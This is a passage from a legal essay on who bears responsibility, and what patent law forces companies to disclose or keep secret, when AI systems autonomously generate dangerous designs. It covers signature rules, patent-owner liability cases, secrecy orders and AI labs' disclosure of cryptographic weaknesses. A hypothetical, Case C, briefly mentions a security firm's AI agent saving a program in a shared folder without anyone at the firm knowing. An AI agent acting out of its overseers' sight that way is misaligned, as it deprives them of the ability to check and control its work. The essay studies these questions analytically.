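The fabricator had the idea for the fatal change. If blame had followed inventorship, it would have fallen on the fabricator's staff. Under the engineers' rule, it fell on the people whose job was to check the change. That rule suits autonomously generated designs because it applies no matter who or what had the idea, as long as a qualified person has to approve the design.

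Requiring a signature can produce a scapegoat. A company could have a junior employee sign hundreds of AI-generated designs a week, with no time to study them and no real freedom to refuse, and then blame that employee for an accident. This would create the "moral crumple zone" that Mukherjee and Chang warn about. Medical publishing already has a milder version of the problem in reverse, since senior researchers sometimes put their names on papers they had little to do with.

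The engineers' rule guards against this better than the journals' rule does, because signing without control is itself an offence. An engineer who is told to seal unfamiliar plans has a strong reason to refuse, and the employer cannot have someone unlicensed do it instead. Gillum ran the firm and could have insisted on a calculation, so he was not a scapegoat. But the protection fails if the signer cannot understand the design. Someone who approves a compound designed by an AI system only because the system's explanation sounds plausible has not really reviewed it, even if they hold a licence. A signature rule also needs to leave the company liable, or the company would have an incentive to hire someone to take the blame.

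In Case A, the useful signature would have come from a toxicologist who had to see test results before any sample left the building. The toxicologist would probably have asked why nobody had tested for respiratory toxicity and held the sample back. The chemist named on the patent had no such duty and perhaps no authority to delay the shipment. A signature rule would have helped less in Case C, where nobody at the security firm knew there was a program to approve. The firm would first have needed to check what its agent was saving in the shared folder.

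## Whether inventors and patent owners answer for harm

Step 3 of the argument from the human name is the claim that the law holds the originator of a design responsible for the harm it does. People hurt by patented products have sometimes sued the patent owner. American courts have let them win only when the owner did more than own and license the patent, for example by choosing the dangerous ingredient. A suit against an employed inventor is even less likely to succeed, because the inventor usually doesn't own the patent and makes few decisions about the product.

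### A right to stop other people

A US patent gives its owner a right to exclude others from the invention but does not give the owner a right to use it, as Patricia Farnese explains in *Patently Unreasonable* (2004). Suppose one company patents a family of compounds and a second company later patents an unusually effective member of that family. The second company has a valid patent but cannot make its own compound without the first company's permission.

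A patent does not guarantee safety either. Examiners ask whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious, and whether the application describes it properly. They do not run safety tests, and the owner does not promise that the invention is harmless.

A patent licence is mainly the owner's promise not to sue the licensee for infringement. The licensee decides whether to make the product, which materials to use and how to protect its workers. Many licences also include technical help, quality rules or a brand name, and these extras matter a great deal in deciding whether the owner is liable for an injury.

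### Must an inventor be able to bear responsibility?

Haochen Sun's *Artificial Intelligence Inventions* (2022) explicitly connects inventorship with responsibility. Sun, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, thought that the British and American courts in the DABUS cases had relied too heavily on the literal meaning of "inventor" and proposed three principles to guide them. One of the principles rests on this argument:

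1. The law gives rights only to those who can bear the responsibilities attached to them.
2. Patent rights come with responsibilities that fall on the inventor.
3. AI systems cannot currently bear those responsibilities.
4. So patent law should not, for now, recognise AI systems as inventors.

The third premise is easy to accept because an AI system cannot swear an oath, and no court can fine or imprison it for lying. Lawyers cannot question it about what information it had, and working out which of its data led to an invention may be impractical.

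The first premise is less secure. If an inventor has died or lost legal capacity, US law lets the applicant file a substitute statement. Sun rejects a proposal to allow this for AI systems, because no one could enforce the penalties for a false statement against them. But no one can enforce those penalties against a dead inventor either, and the law still recognises that person as the inventor. Sun could reply that the dead inventor, unlike the machine, was once able to take responsibility.

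For injured people, the second premise matters most. Sun discusses four responsibilities, which protect different people.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| True inventorship | Swearing to a belief that one is the original inventor | The patent office and the real inventor |
| Sufficient disclosure | Telling the patent office what one knows that bears on whether the invention deserves a patent | The patent office, competitors and the public |
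| Infringement | Not using other people's patented inventions without permission | Other patent owners |
| Defective AI | Answering for injury or loss that a badly designed invention causes | Injured people |

Only the duty to answer for defective inventions concerns injuries to outsiders, and it is the duty least connected to inventorship. Sun first says that the law holds inventors liable if they design their inventions defectively. But Sun's "obvious target" for an injured person's lawsuit is a user who generates inventions with an AI system and then produces and markets them. That user would be liable for producing and marketing a dangerous product, even if somebody else had invented it.

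Sun also describes a patent as a right to make and sell the invention. This makes it sound like a permit, and permits for dangerous activities often come with safety duties. But a patent is a right to exclude competitors, which has no such natural connection with safety.

For harder cases, Sun borrows a doctrine from company law called piercing the corporate veil. Courts sometimes disregard a company's separate legal identity, for instance when its owners treat its money as their own or use the company to commit fraud. Sun would have courts similarly look behind an AI system to find whoever controls it or uses it for their own ends. For example, the owner of a powerful system might require its customers to hand over the patents on anything they develop with it, while the customers make and sell the products. The patent owner and the seller would then be different companies, and a court would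 have to examine what each controlled.

This is a sensible test, but it depends on control, so it would give the same answer whoever the patent named as inventor. Sun's conclusion doesn't support step 3 either. Even if an inventor must be able to bear responsibility, it doesn't follow that inventors are responsible for injuries. Similarly, courts want witnesses they can punish for lying, but that doesn't make a witness to a car crash liable for it.

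### The fire doors in Pecher

Factory workers and their families tried to hold a patent owner responsible for a product that another company had made. In 1956 Owens-Illinois licensed its 1952 US patent on a fire door to Roddis Plywood, which ran a factory in Marshfield, Wisconsin. Weyerhaeuser bought Roddis in 1960. Until 1978, the factory made at least some of its fire doors with asbestos, and six of its workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos.

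Wisconsin law generally limits workers injured on the job to a compensation scheme, so they cannot also sue their employer. That made Owens-Illinois an attractive defendant. The workers argued that the company had designed the doors and should therefore be liable for the asbestos in them.

The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit called these claims frivolous. Judge Manion wrote in *Janet Pecher v. Owens-Illinois, Inc* (2017) that courts unanimously agree that product liability "cannot attach to the mere licensing of a patent". He added that when courts have held a licensor liable for something it did not manufacture, there has always been "some additional factor".

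Manion's main reason was that Owens-Illinois had not caused the injuries in any meaningful sense. He also worried about where such liability would end, since universities often license patents to companies that license them again. If a distant licensee built the invention out of a toxic substance, he asked, why not hold "the lab researcher himself personally liable"? He wrote that the patent system is not a substitute for workers' compensation. Manufacturing ball bearings, for example, involves molten metal, and workers might foreseeably burn themselves, but nobody blames the owner of a patent on the process.

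Manion's lab researcher is in much the same position as the chemist in Case A. Manion offered the example as an absurd result that no court should accept. His remark does not bind later courts because no researcher was being sued, but it suggests how they might react to a claim against someone merely for being the inventor.

The ruling has limits that matter for dangerous designs. The patent's claims required a core of rigid, fireproof, lightweight material and did not mention asbestos. Later versions listed asbestos boards among several possible materials, including gypsum and mineral wool. The factory could have used the patent without asbestos, and the court objected particularly to making Owens-Illinois pay for "non-essential features" of somebody else's product. If a patent covers a toxic compound, however, every licensee that makes the invention also makes the hazard. The court was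 also impatient because the workers' side had revived claims that some of them had already agreed to drop.

The trial judge, William Conley, had taken the mention of asbestos more seriously. In *Boyer v. Weyerhaeuser Company*, a 2014 decision from the Western District of Wisconsin about one of the six workers, he asked whether licensing a patent that specified asbestos for the door's core could be negligent. He held that it could not if licensing was all the company had done. He relied partly on a 2007 appeals court decision that rejected a similar claim over an insulation patent, which covered some formulas with asbestos and some without. In both cases, then, a licensee could have avoided the hazard. Neither decision settles whether a patent owner is liable when the patented invention is itself the hazard.

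Conley dismissed the strict liability claim because Wisconsin imposes that liability only on those who make, distribute or sell a product. Owens-Illinois had also once made its own asbestos door cores under the brand name Kaylo. Conley gave the worker and his wife 30 days to allege, if they honestly could, that the company had sold those cores to the Marshfield factory. That would have been an ordinary claim against a seller, unrelated to the patent.

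Another difficulty with tying liability to patents is that people can go on making a dangerous product long after its patent expires. According to the dates in the two opinions, the licence was due to end when the patent expired in 1969, but Milton Boyer, the worker in Conley's case, started at the factory in about 1973. Neither court relied on this gap.

### When a patent owner does have to pay

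The Tile Council of North America, a trade association, lost a case that resembled *Pecher* in some ways. According to GRSM's *Trademark Licensors as Apparent Manufacturers in Product Liability Cases*, the association had developed and patented a formula for mortar that contained asbestos. It licensed manufacturers to make and sell the mortar but did neither itself. The estate of Hannibal Saldibar, a tile-setter who had developed mesothelioma, sued the association in Connecticut.

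In May 2012 a jury awarded the estate $1.6 million in compensation. The jury also found that the association had recklessly disregarded the safety of people who used the mortar, so the court added $800,000 in punitive damages, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Jury Holds Trade Association Responsible for Tile-Setter's Mesothelioma* (2012). The trial judge let the verdict stand, and Foley Hoag noted that the association had appealed.

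National Law Review's *New Concerns Over Product Liability Risk Trademark Licensors* reports that the association did more than license its patents. It set the percentage of asbestos in the mortar and told manufacturers to buy a particular fibre from a particular supplier. It also required tests, charged fees and made the manufacturers sell the mortar under its name. Connecticut law treats a company as the manufacturer if it presents itself as one, and the judge decided that this rule applied to the association because of its control over the product.

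Owens-Illinois left the choice of core material to the factory, whereas the Tile Council chose the asbestos. The Tile Council's patents probably helped it impose its terms, because a manufacturer that refused them risked an infringement suit. But it was liable because it dictated the ingredients, and a company that did the same under an ordinary supply contract could face the same claim.

Trademark owners have a closer connection to the buyer than patent owners do, since a familiar brand suggests that a product is well made. But American courts increasingly require more than a trademark on a product to hold the trademark's owner liable. In the Nevada case *Hernandez v. The Home Depot, Inc.*, Oscar Hernandez alleged that a nail gun fell and fired a nail into his chest. Other companies had designed and manufactured the tool, and Home Depot sold it under the RIDGID brand, which it had licensed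 from Ridge Tool Company.

The Nevada Supreme Court held in 2025 that Ridge Tool, which had only licensed its name, was not strictly liable. Such a company usually cannot remove a hazard from a product that others design, make and sell. The result would be different if the licensor had participated substantially in the design, manufacture or distribution, and injured people can still bring other claims against a licensor, such as negligence. Two justices dissented, arguing that a trusted name helps a dangerous product to sell, so a company that profits from lending its name should have a reason to check the product. A patent owner that lends no name to a product cannot mislead buyers in this way, so its defence is stronger than Ridge Tool's.

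Otis, the escalator company, had done enough to be liable for an escalator made in a Chinese factory. New England Biz Law Update (2011) reports that Otis had assigned its own managers to the factory, including people responsible for production. The escalator carried the Otis trademark and no other name. A Massachusetts appeals court upheld a $3.5 million verdict against Otis, and interest added another $3.3 million.

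These rulings could discourage licensors from getting involved in safety, because a patent owner that insists on tests and inspections starts to look like a manufacturer rather than a mere licensor. A National Law Review article advises trademark licensors to consider how much control they exercise. Trademark owners cannot withdraw completely, because they may lose a trademark if they don't supervise the quality of the goods. Tushnet (2010) notes that courts have generally not treated this duty as enough, by itself, to make a trademark owner liable for injuries. Patent owners have no similar duty, so they can be less involved. A court might well be more sympathetic to an owner that required safety tests than to one that required asbestos, but a cautious company would not want to rely on that.

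### A proposal to make patent owners liable

Farnese, a law professor at the University of Saskatchewan, argued in 2004 that patent owners should be liable when their inventions cause injury. Her main examples came from agricultural biotechnology. US regulators had approved a genetically modified corn called StarLink as animal feed but not as human food, because it resembled known allergens. But it repeatedly turned up in food, and manufacturers had to recall many products. Farmers sued over their losses, and the contamination also lowered prices for farmers whose crops contained no StarLink.

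Farnese starts from the fact that a patent is a form of property. The common law expects owners to use their property without injuring others, and she finds nothing in the Patent Act or earlier cases that exempts patent owners. These owners profit from the invention, know it better than anyone and can use licences to restrict how others use it or to require warnings. She concludes that it is unfair to let them collect the profits for the life of the patent and leave everyone else with the long-term damage.

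Even Farnese does not think that inventing something makes a person liable for it. She doubts that publishing the specifications in a patent on a "death ray" would be enough to create a legal duty, partly because the law protects free speech. She thinks the duty arises when the owner licenses or sells the invention. She would expect more care from a professional inventor at a university or company than from an amateur with a lucky idea, and less from a non-profit owner that lets people use the invention for free.

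Farnese suggests using a formula from a 1947 American case to judge whether an owner was careful enough. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. For modified corn, a court would compare the cost of preventing its pollen from spreading with the likelihood and cost of contaminating a neighbour's crop. She would also make owners strictly liable for dangerous designs, but mostly not for manufacturing faults, because owners have little control over mass production.

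Critics would say that this threatens innovation. Farnese answers that people also invent out of curiosity or for the respect of their peers. She gives the example of Charles Goodyear, who accidentally dropped treated rubber on a hot stove and noticed that it did not melt. Her answer is more convincing for Goodyear than for a drug company that must persuade investors to fund years of trials. She also says that investors already accept other risks, and she wants inventors of dangerous technology to hesitate.

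Farnese's comparison with other property is weaker. A landowner who lets a fire spread has misused the land, but the corn itself harmed the StarLink farmers, not the patent right to stop others from growing it. Farnese acknowledged that nobody had yet litigated her theory against a patent owner. Thirteen years later, the Seventh Circuit agreed with Owens-Illinois that no decision anywhere supported the similar theory in *Pecher*. The ruling doesn't exclude all the liability she wanted, since a patent owner may supply the "additional factor" by writing detailed safety conditions into its licences.

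Liability that depends on having a patent would also be easy to avoid. In Case B, a microbe meant to protect crops escapes and makes a woman ill, which is the kind of harm Farnese had in mind, but nobody has applied for a patent on the microbe. Under Farnese's proposal, the agricultural company would take on a new liability risk if it patented and licensed the microbe, and could avoid that risk by keeping the design secret. The contractor whose containment equipment failed could be negligent whether or not the microbe was patented.

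Farnese also assumes that the first owner of a patent, being the inventor, has "intimate knowledge" of the product and is therefore in the best position to warn people. Owners who bought the patent or employed the inventor may know less, but somebody once understood the invention well. Autonomously generated designs undermine this assumption. If the chemist in Case A only forwarded the system's top result, perhaps nobody at the drug company understands the compound. The company could still have tested it, which is a better reason to expect a warning from the company than the chemist's name on the patent.

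### Using a patent to prove what its owner knew

A patent can help an injured person's case even if owning it creates no liability. Applicants have to say what the invention is for, and they have good reason to describe its uses broadly. Farnese points out that this makes it hard for them to claim later that they never expected certain people to come into contact with the invention. The inventor of a breast implant, for example, can't plausibly say he never expected women to receive it. Licences can also serve as evidence, because an owner that licenses a company to manufacture a product must expect that company's workers to handle it.

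By that reasoning, Owens-Illinois should have expected factory workers to handle the core of its fire door, but it won anyway. An injured person therefore has to show both that the patent owner could foresee who might be hurt and that it did something the law holds it responsible for, such as supplying the product or choosing the material.

Patents can also help show that a product's design was defective. Some American courts require the injured person to prove that a safer design was feasible, and Volpe (2012), in *Applying Patent Teachings in Product Liability Cases*, recommends searching patents for evidence of a defect or of how safe the product was compared with others. An earlier patent on a safer version would show that someone had already thought of it. If the manufacturer owned that patent, it could hardly claim not to have known of the safer design. A patent application may also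 criticise existing products as dangerous to make the new one look better, and if it does, its filing date shows that the applicant knew of the danger by then.

A mention of asbestos in a patent does not prove that anyone had studied its effects, because patent lawyers often list many possible materials and uses to make the patent as broad as they can. If an application omits a hazard, that proves little about whether anyone knew of it, because applications are written to obtain patents, not to assess safety.

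In Case A, the drug company might copy the AI system's explanation of the compound into its patent application. If the explanation mentioned a possible effect on the lungs, the company would struggle to deny that it had that information, even if none of its staff had understood it. If the application discussed only the disease target, the technician's lawyer would need the company's internal records and the system's logs to show what information the company had.

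### Case A with a separate manufacturer

In Case A as originally described, the drug company owns the patent and sends the untested sample to the laboratory. It could be liable for sending the sample even if it owned no patent. To see what ownership adds, suppose instead that the drug company licenses the patent to a chemical manufacturer, which makes the compound and sends the laboratory the untested sample that injures the technician.

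The technician's most straightforward claim is against the manufacturer, which made and supplied the compound. Whether the claim succeeds depends on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. The manufacturer could not defend itself by saying that someone else had invented the compound.

The drug company would rely on *Pecher* and say that it had only licensed a patent. The technician could answer that the asbestos in the fire doors was optional, whereas nobody could use this patent without making the harmful compound. That difference is real but probably not enough, given how broadly the Seventh Circuit described the protection for mere licensors. The technician would have a better chance of succeeding by showing that the drug company did more than license the patent. For example, it may have known of a risk to the lungs and sent the manufacturer its technical data without mentioning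 it. Or, like the Tile Council, it may have dictated how to make the compound and required its own name on the container.

The chemist would not be liable merely for being the inventor. If the chemist had seen a toxicity warning and concealed it, the technician might have a claim based on that, and the employer would normally have to pay. The same would be true if a colleague not named on the patent had concealed the warning.

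Now suppose the drug company admits that nobody conceived the compound and so gets no US patent. It still gives the manufacturer the formula and technical data under a contract. The table compares the technician's possible claims in the two situations.

| Claim | Chemist named, patent granted | No inventor, no patent |
|---|---|---|
| Against the manufacturer for supplying a harmful compound | Possible | Unchanged |
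| Against the drug company for withholding a known risk | Possible if it knew | Unchanged |
| Against the drug company for controlling production | Possible if it did so | Possible, but it has less power to impose its terms |
| Against the drug company for licensing the patent, under Farnese's proposal | Possible if a court adopted the proposal | None |
| Against the chemist for being the inventor | None | None |

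The only claim lost is one that no American court appears to have accepted. The drug company's loss of bargaining power could matter more in practice. A patent would let it refuse a license to anyone who would not test the compound first. Without one, it can still enforce its contract with the manufacturer, but it generally can't stop an unrelated company that learns the formula legitimately from making the compound without testing it. If several companies did so, the next injured technician might first have to find out which one made the sample.

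## What patent law makes applicants disclose or keep secret

A company can legitimately learn a rival's formula by reading its patent application, because getting a patent requires publishing the invention. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) argues that the audience for these documents has changed and that they now form the world's largest open-source intelligence database. Publishing a dangerous invention is itself a risk, so governments keep some applications secret. These secrecy rules address danger more directly than the rest of patent law, so they are a good place to look for a duty imposed on inventors for the public's benefit.

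### Instructions that a skilled reader can follow

Under the enablement requirement, a US patent application must describe the invention in enough detail for someone with ordinary skill in the field to make and use it. That person may have to do some routine testing, but not a research project. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that an applicant who claims a whole class of substances must enable the whole class. A broad patent on a family of hazardous compounds therefore has to disclose more than a narrow one.

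An applicant who cannot describe a microbe in writing well enough for others to reproduce it can deposit a sample with a recognised culture collection. The collection must make the sample available once the patent office grants a US patent.

The USPTO normally publishes an application 18 months after its earliest filing date, often before an examiner has decided whether to grant the patent. The description stays public even if the patent is later refused.

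Enablement depends on the text of the application, not on what anyone at the company understood. An AI system could write instructions that a skilled chemist can follow even if nobody can explain why the compound works. Skilled readers can therefore learn as much from an application for an autonomously generated design as from any other.

Applicants do not have to include safety warnings. In Case A, the drug company must explain how to make its compound and what the compound is good for. It does not have to test the compound for respiratory toxicity first, or say that it hasn't.

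### The duty of candour

People involved in a US patent application must tell the patent office what they know that is material to patentability. Material facts are, roughly, those that would count against granting the patent or contradict the applicant's arguments. The Code of Federal Regulations (2002) lists who owes this duty of candour: each named inventor, each attorney or agent who works on the application, and anyone else who is substantively involved and is associated with the inventor or the patent's owner. The current version adds people associated with the applicant. According to the USPTO, the duty applies "only to individuals, not to organizations", although a company can lose rights because of what its people did.

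A compound's danger is rarely material to whether it can be patented, because a poison can be new, useful and not obvious. A chemist who knows that the compound damages lungs can usually leave this out of the patent application. But if the chemist's company told the examiner that the compound was safer than an older one, a test result showing the opposite would be material.

A court can make the whole patent unenforceable if someone withheld a fact to deceive the patent office, and the office would not have granted the patent had it known that fact. A competitor accused of infringement is usually the one who asks for this. The injured technician cannot sue for breach of the duty to disclose.

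### Whether applicants must mention AI

No US rule specifically requires patent applicants to report that they used AI, whereas people who register a copyright must disclose AI-generated material. Manatt's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance* suggests that a patent owner's lawyers could defend not disclosing an AI tool by arguing that it worked like any other software, so its use was not material to patentability. The law firm expects opponents to claim that the tool had found earlier inventions that the inventor should have disclosed, or that the applicant withheld analyses the tool had written.

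The software argument is reasonable when AI only helped. It is much weaker when AI generated the design autonomously, because US law requires a human inventor, so the fact that nobody conceived the invention counts against granting the patent. If the drug company's attorney knows that the chemist only forwarded the system's top result, the attorney probably has to tell the patent office. An attorney who never asks how the company found the compound may not know enough to have that duty.

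The European Patent Convention contains no comparable general duty of candour. Applicants must name an inventor and pass on certain search results from other patent offices, but they do not have to say whether they used AI. Volunteering that a machine conceived the invention can contradict the inventor form and lead the EPO to refuse the application, as happened to Thaler.

China requires applicants to act honestly and to name a natural person as inventor. To deter people from filing worthless applications in bulk, it also forbids applications whose content is mainly random computer output. These rules do not create a general duty to declare AI involvement. China's revised examination guidelines, in force since January 2026, require more detail, such as how the model is built and trained, when the invention is itself an AI system. They do not require this detail for a compound that an AI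 system designed.

### US secrecy orders

Because patent applicants have to publish working instructions, the United States began suppressing some applications during the First World War. It revived these temporary measures in the Second World War, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made them permanent (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*).

Patent office staff compare new applications with a list of sensitive subjects and refer some of them to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order. The most recent list the public can read dates from 1971. Nestor reports that it included chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. The government blacked out almost all of the later versions it released, so applicants can't check whether their inventions are on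 the list.

A secrecy order stops publication and prevents the office from granting the patent. According to USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, it covers the invention in any form, as well as other applications that disclose a significant part of it. USPTO's *Examination of Secrecy Order Cases* explains that examiners with security clearances still assess whether the invention qualifies for a patent. Orders last a year, and agencies can have them renewed any number of times. Anyone who knows of an order and wilfully discloses the invention without permission faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

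*National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an online analysis whose figures now run to 2025, counts 6,543 secrecy orders in force in 2025, the latest figure available, with 102 new orders and 30 withdrawn that year. This agrees with the patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which show 6,471 orders in force at the end of September 2024. New orders had risen from 45 in fiscal year 2020 to 356 in 2024, when the Navy requested 168.

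Applicants file roughly 600,000 patent applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), and about one in 6,000 led to a new secrecy order in 2025. Most orders apply to inventions developed with government support, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, counts 18 new ones on private inventors in fiscal year 2025. The patent office counted none the year before.

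A drug company's AI-generated compound is therefore unlikely to receive a secrecy order unless it resembles something the military already worries about. Military, intelligence, energy and space agencies requested orders between 2020 and 2024, but no health agency did. The agencies that made requests may be good at recognising a weapon but much less likely to notice that a medicine could damage a technician's lungs.

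A secrecy order may also come too late, because it cannot undo a public disclosure. Nestor argues that since 2013, changes to US patent law have given inventors more room to disclose an invention publicly before they apply for a patent. Nestor also thinks that orders against private inventors may violate the constitutional protection of free speech, and that applicants have great difficulty getting a court to consider the point.

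AI creates a further weakness in secrecy orders. In Case A, the software company's logs may contain the compound, and the same system could suggest it to another customer. If that customer published the compound without knowing of the order, it would not commit an offence under the secrecy statute. If the software company were foreign, the patent office's instructions would apparently forbid the drug company to tell it about the order. The drug company would instead have to report to the patent office that a foreign company had the information.

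### Permission to file abroad

Without limits on foreign filing, an applicant could defeat a secrecy order by filing in another country first. According to USPTO's *Foreign Filing Licenses*, an applicant needs a licence to file abroad for an invention made in the United States, unless at least six months have passed since the US filing and no secrecy order is in force. A US application automatically counts as a request for the licence. Someone who files abroad without a licence can lose the US patent, and doing so wilfully is a crime with the same maximum penalty as breaking a secrecy order.

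The licence depends on where the invention was made, which may be hard to determine for an autonomously generated design. Suppose an American chemist types a request in Boston, the AI system runs on servers in Ireland, and nobody conceives the resulting compound. A court could decide that the invention was made where the chemist was, where the servers were, or in the laboratory where someone first made the compound. The location also affects secrecy orders, because the patent office does not send defence agencies any applications for inventions made outside the United States.

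British law mostly avoids this problem because its rule depends on where the applicant lives or is based, not on where a machine ran. Under section 23 of the Patents Act 1977, people resident in the United Kingdom need permission before they file certain sensitive applications abroad, unless they filed in Britain at least six weeks earlier and the patent office has imposed no restrictions.

Section 22 lets the British patent office restrict publication of information that might harm national security or "the safety of the public". Public safety is a broader ground than the American one. A crop microbe that makes people ill, like the one in Case B, might qualify even if it didn't interest a defence agency. But both sections apply only to patent applications, and nobody has filed one for that microbe.

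### Inventions that no one may patent

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 bars patents on inventions that are useful solely in atomic weapons, so the bar does not cover technology that also has a civilian use. US patent law has no similar bar for chemical, biological or cyber weapons.

The same Act requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy to report it to the government within 180 days of having reason to recognise that use, unless they apply for a patent in time. Unlike ordinary patent rules, this duty applies even to people who would prefer to tell no one about their invention. It also applies to companies, which the Act defines as "persons". If a company argued that it had not "made" an invention because an AI system produced it, a court would have good reason to reject that argument, since the duty exists to inform the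 government about nuclear technology.

The EPO's examination guidelines give anti-personnel mines as an obvious example of what Europe's public-order and morality exclusion covers. Under the same guidelines, an examiner should not object to a method for breaking open locked safes, which a burglar could misuse but a locksmith might need in an emergency. Like the safe-breaking method, most dangerous designs will also have a legitimate use. The compound in Case A, for instance, is meant to treat a disease.

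The exclusion prevents a patent but not necessarily publication. The EPO normally publishes applications after 18 months, and examiners may not raise a moral objection until later. If they then refused the patent, the instructions would already be public. The EPO can omit offensive passages from the published version, but its guidelines on this concern material such as incitement to crime and obscenity.

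Article 5 of China's Patent Law similarly bars patents on inventions that break the law, violate social morality or harm the public interest. The guidelines still allow patents on lawful inventions that people could abuse, such as medical poisons and narcotics. The 2026 revision of the guidelines applies Article 5 to AI systems. Its examples include a shop system that records customers' faces without consent and a driverless car that considers pedestrians' sex and age when deciding whom to protect. These examples concern how AI systems treat people, so the revision adds little about dangerous things that an AI system designs.

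### Export rules treat published patents as public

Governments also restrict the export of technical information about weapons and sensitive technology. In the United States, a foreign-filing licence covers exports made to prepare and pursue a foreign patent application, so the applicant does not need separate permission under the main export regulations. The licence does not cover technical data that is unnecessary for the application, such as manufacturing details for a foreign supplier.

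Once a patent office publishes an application, US export rules generally treat its contents as public information that anyone may send abroad. The physical product may still be controlled, so a company could need an export licence to ship a chemical overseas but not to email the published application that explains how to make it.

This is sensible for information that any foreign reader can download anyway. But it means that the patent office's screening may be the last chance to restrict the instructions, and the office decides using a confidential list and whatever the applicant chose to write. If nobody at the company understood that an AI-generated compound was dangerous, the description may give the office no reason to look closely.

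### Inventors, applicants and owners in the statutes

The secrecy rules refer variously to inventors, applicants, owners and anyone at all. The table gives the wording of *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* and neighbouring sections of the U.S. Code, along with the duty of candour and the atomic reporting duty.

| Rule | Who has the duty or right | Effect of having no human inventor |
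|---|---|---|
| Duty of candour | Named inventors, attorneys and others substantively involved | The attorney and colleagues still owe it |
| Appeal against a secrecy order | "The owner of an application" | None |
| Compensation for a secrecy order | "An applicant" and those who take over the applicant's rights | Probably no compensation |
| Loss of the invention's patent rights for breaking an order | "The inventor", successors and closely connected parties | Unclear, but there was probably no patent to lose |
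| Criminal penalty for disclosure | "Whoever" knowingly and wilfully discloses | None |
| Foreign-filing licence | "A person" filing on an invention "made in this country" | The company still needs one, if the invention was made in the US |
| Atomic reporting duty | "Any person" who has made the invention | Arguable, though a company can be a person |

Congress used the word "inventor" in provisions where the penalty is the loss of patent rights. It used "whoever" and "a person" in provisions meant to stop dangerous information from getting out, and those terms cover companies and employees who invented nothing. If a drug company's patent application named no human inventor, the government could still order the company to keep the compound secret.

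The government would probably not compensate the company for keeping the invention secret. An applicant can claim compensation only after the patent office confirms that the application would be ready for a patent if not for the secrecy order. An application with no human inventor should never reach that stage. A company that expects both a refusal and a secrecy order without compensation has little reason to apply.

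### Patents or trade secrets

A company can protect a design as a trade secret instead of patenting it. US law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. The owner does not have to name an inventor or describe the design to an official, and protection does not expire after twenty years. A company can therefore own a design that an AI generated autonomously as a trade secret, even though it cannot honestly patent it.

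Secrecy is a poor substitute for a patent on a medicine, because once the medicine is on sale, competitors can analyse it and lawfully copy what they learn. Secrecy works better for a manufacturing process, a microbe that a company uses only on its own sites, or a program like the one in Case C.

Refusing patents to autonomously generated designs might keep some hazardous instructions out of public databases, but the human-inventor requirement is a poor way to screen out dangerous designs because it applies regardless of how dangerous they are. It excludes even a harmless lamp if a machine conceived it. Companies can often get around the requirement by naming an employee as the inventor, and the patent office then publishes the design. Others might publish the design themselves to stop a rival from patenting it, and no defence agency would see it first.

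Secret designs create a different problem. In Case B, the woman's doctors have no published patent to consult because both companies have kept the microbe confidential. The doctors depend on the companies' cooperation, or on a court or regulator that can demand the information. A patent application might have helped, but only if the patent office had published it before she became ill.

Mukherjee and Chang would let the person who directs an AI system's work, and turns the result into something usable, be the inventor of record even if the system had the decisive idea. That would give companies a reason to bring such designs back to the patent office, which would screen them for threats to national security and, in nearly all cases, publish them. The safety benefit would be limited, because the office refers few applications and does no testing, but its files would give researchers and regulators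 some idea of what companies were designing.

The human-inventor requirement probably has only a small effect on what gets published, because patent offices rarely check who conceived an invention. If they began to check, more companies would have to either keep inventions conceived by AI secret or publish them themselves.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Patents seem to have played no part in the most prominent recent decision to withhold details of a dangerous discovery involving AI. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their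 methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Officials had already told the public part of the story. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced on 2 December that American companies had disclosed the discoveries. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

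In their statement, the companies cite no law that required them to report the weaknesses, and patent law did not require it. People seeking a patent owe a duty of candour to the patent office, the foreign-filing rules apply to people filing abroad, and the atomic reporting duty covers only nuclear inventions. The government can impose a secrecy order only on a patent application, and the companies mention no application. A mathematical weakness is not patentable by itself, although someone might try to patent a technique for exploiting it.

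Export rules might have limited which foreigners the companies could tell, but such a limit would not have required them to report. A government contract or the separate rules on reporting AI safety incidents could have required it, but the companies mention neither. They present their testing as best practice in cryptography and say that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. On the public evidence, they appear to have reported voluntarily.

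The patent system would have been a poor fit for this discovery. An application would have had to teach skilled readers how to use the technique, and only a secrecy order would have stopped the application from being published. By withholding the methods, the companies gave people who run vulnerable systems time to change those systems. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption standards in the first half of 2027.

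A secrecy order has some formal safeguards that private reporting by companies lacks. The government must renew the order every year, the owner of the application can appeal, and the patent office counts the orders in force. No such count exists for discoveries that companies report privately. The Rupture Brief objects that such knowledge increasingly belongs to two AI companies and their government contacts.

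The statement credits unnamed researchers and does not specify how much of the decisive idea came from the models. The government could respond without settling that question because it knew which companies had the findings. Patent law would also have allowed either company to keep the findings secret.

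## Who pays when an AI-generated design injures someone

People injured by a design can sue even if the design was kept secret. They would mostly rely on negligence or product liability, neither of which depends on who invented the design. Their claims can still fail for other reasons, and if they win, they will collect little from a company that has no money.

### What an injured person has to prove

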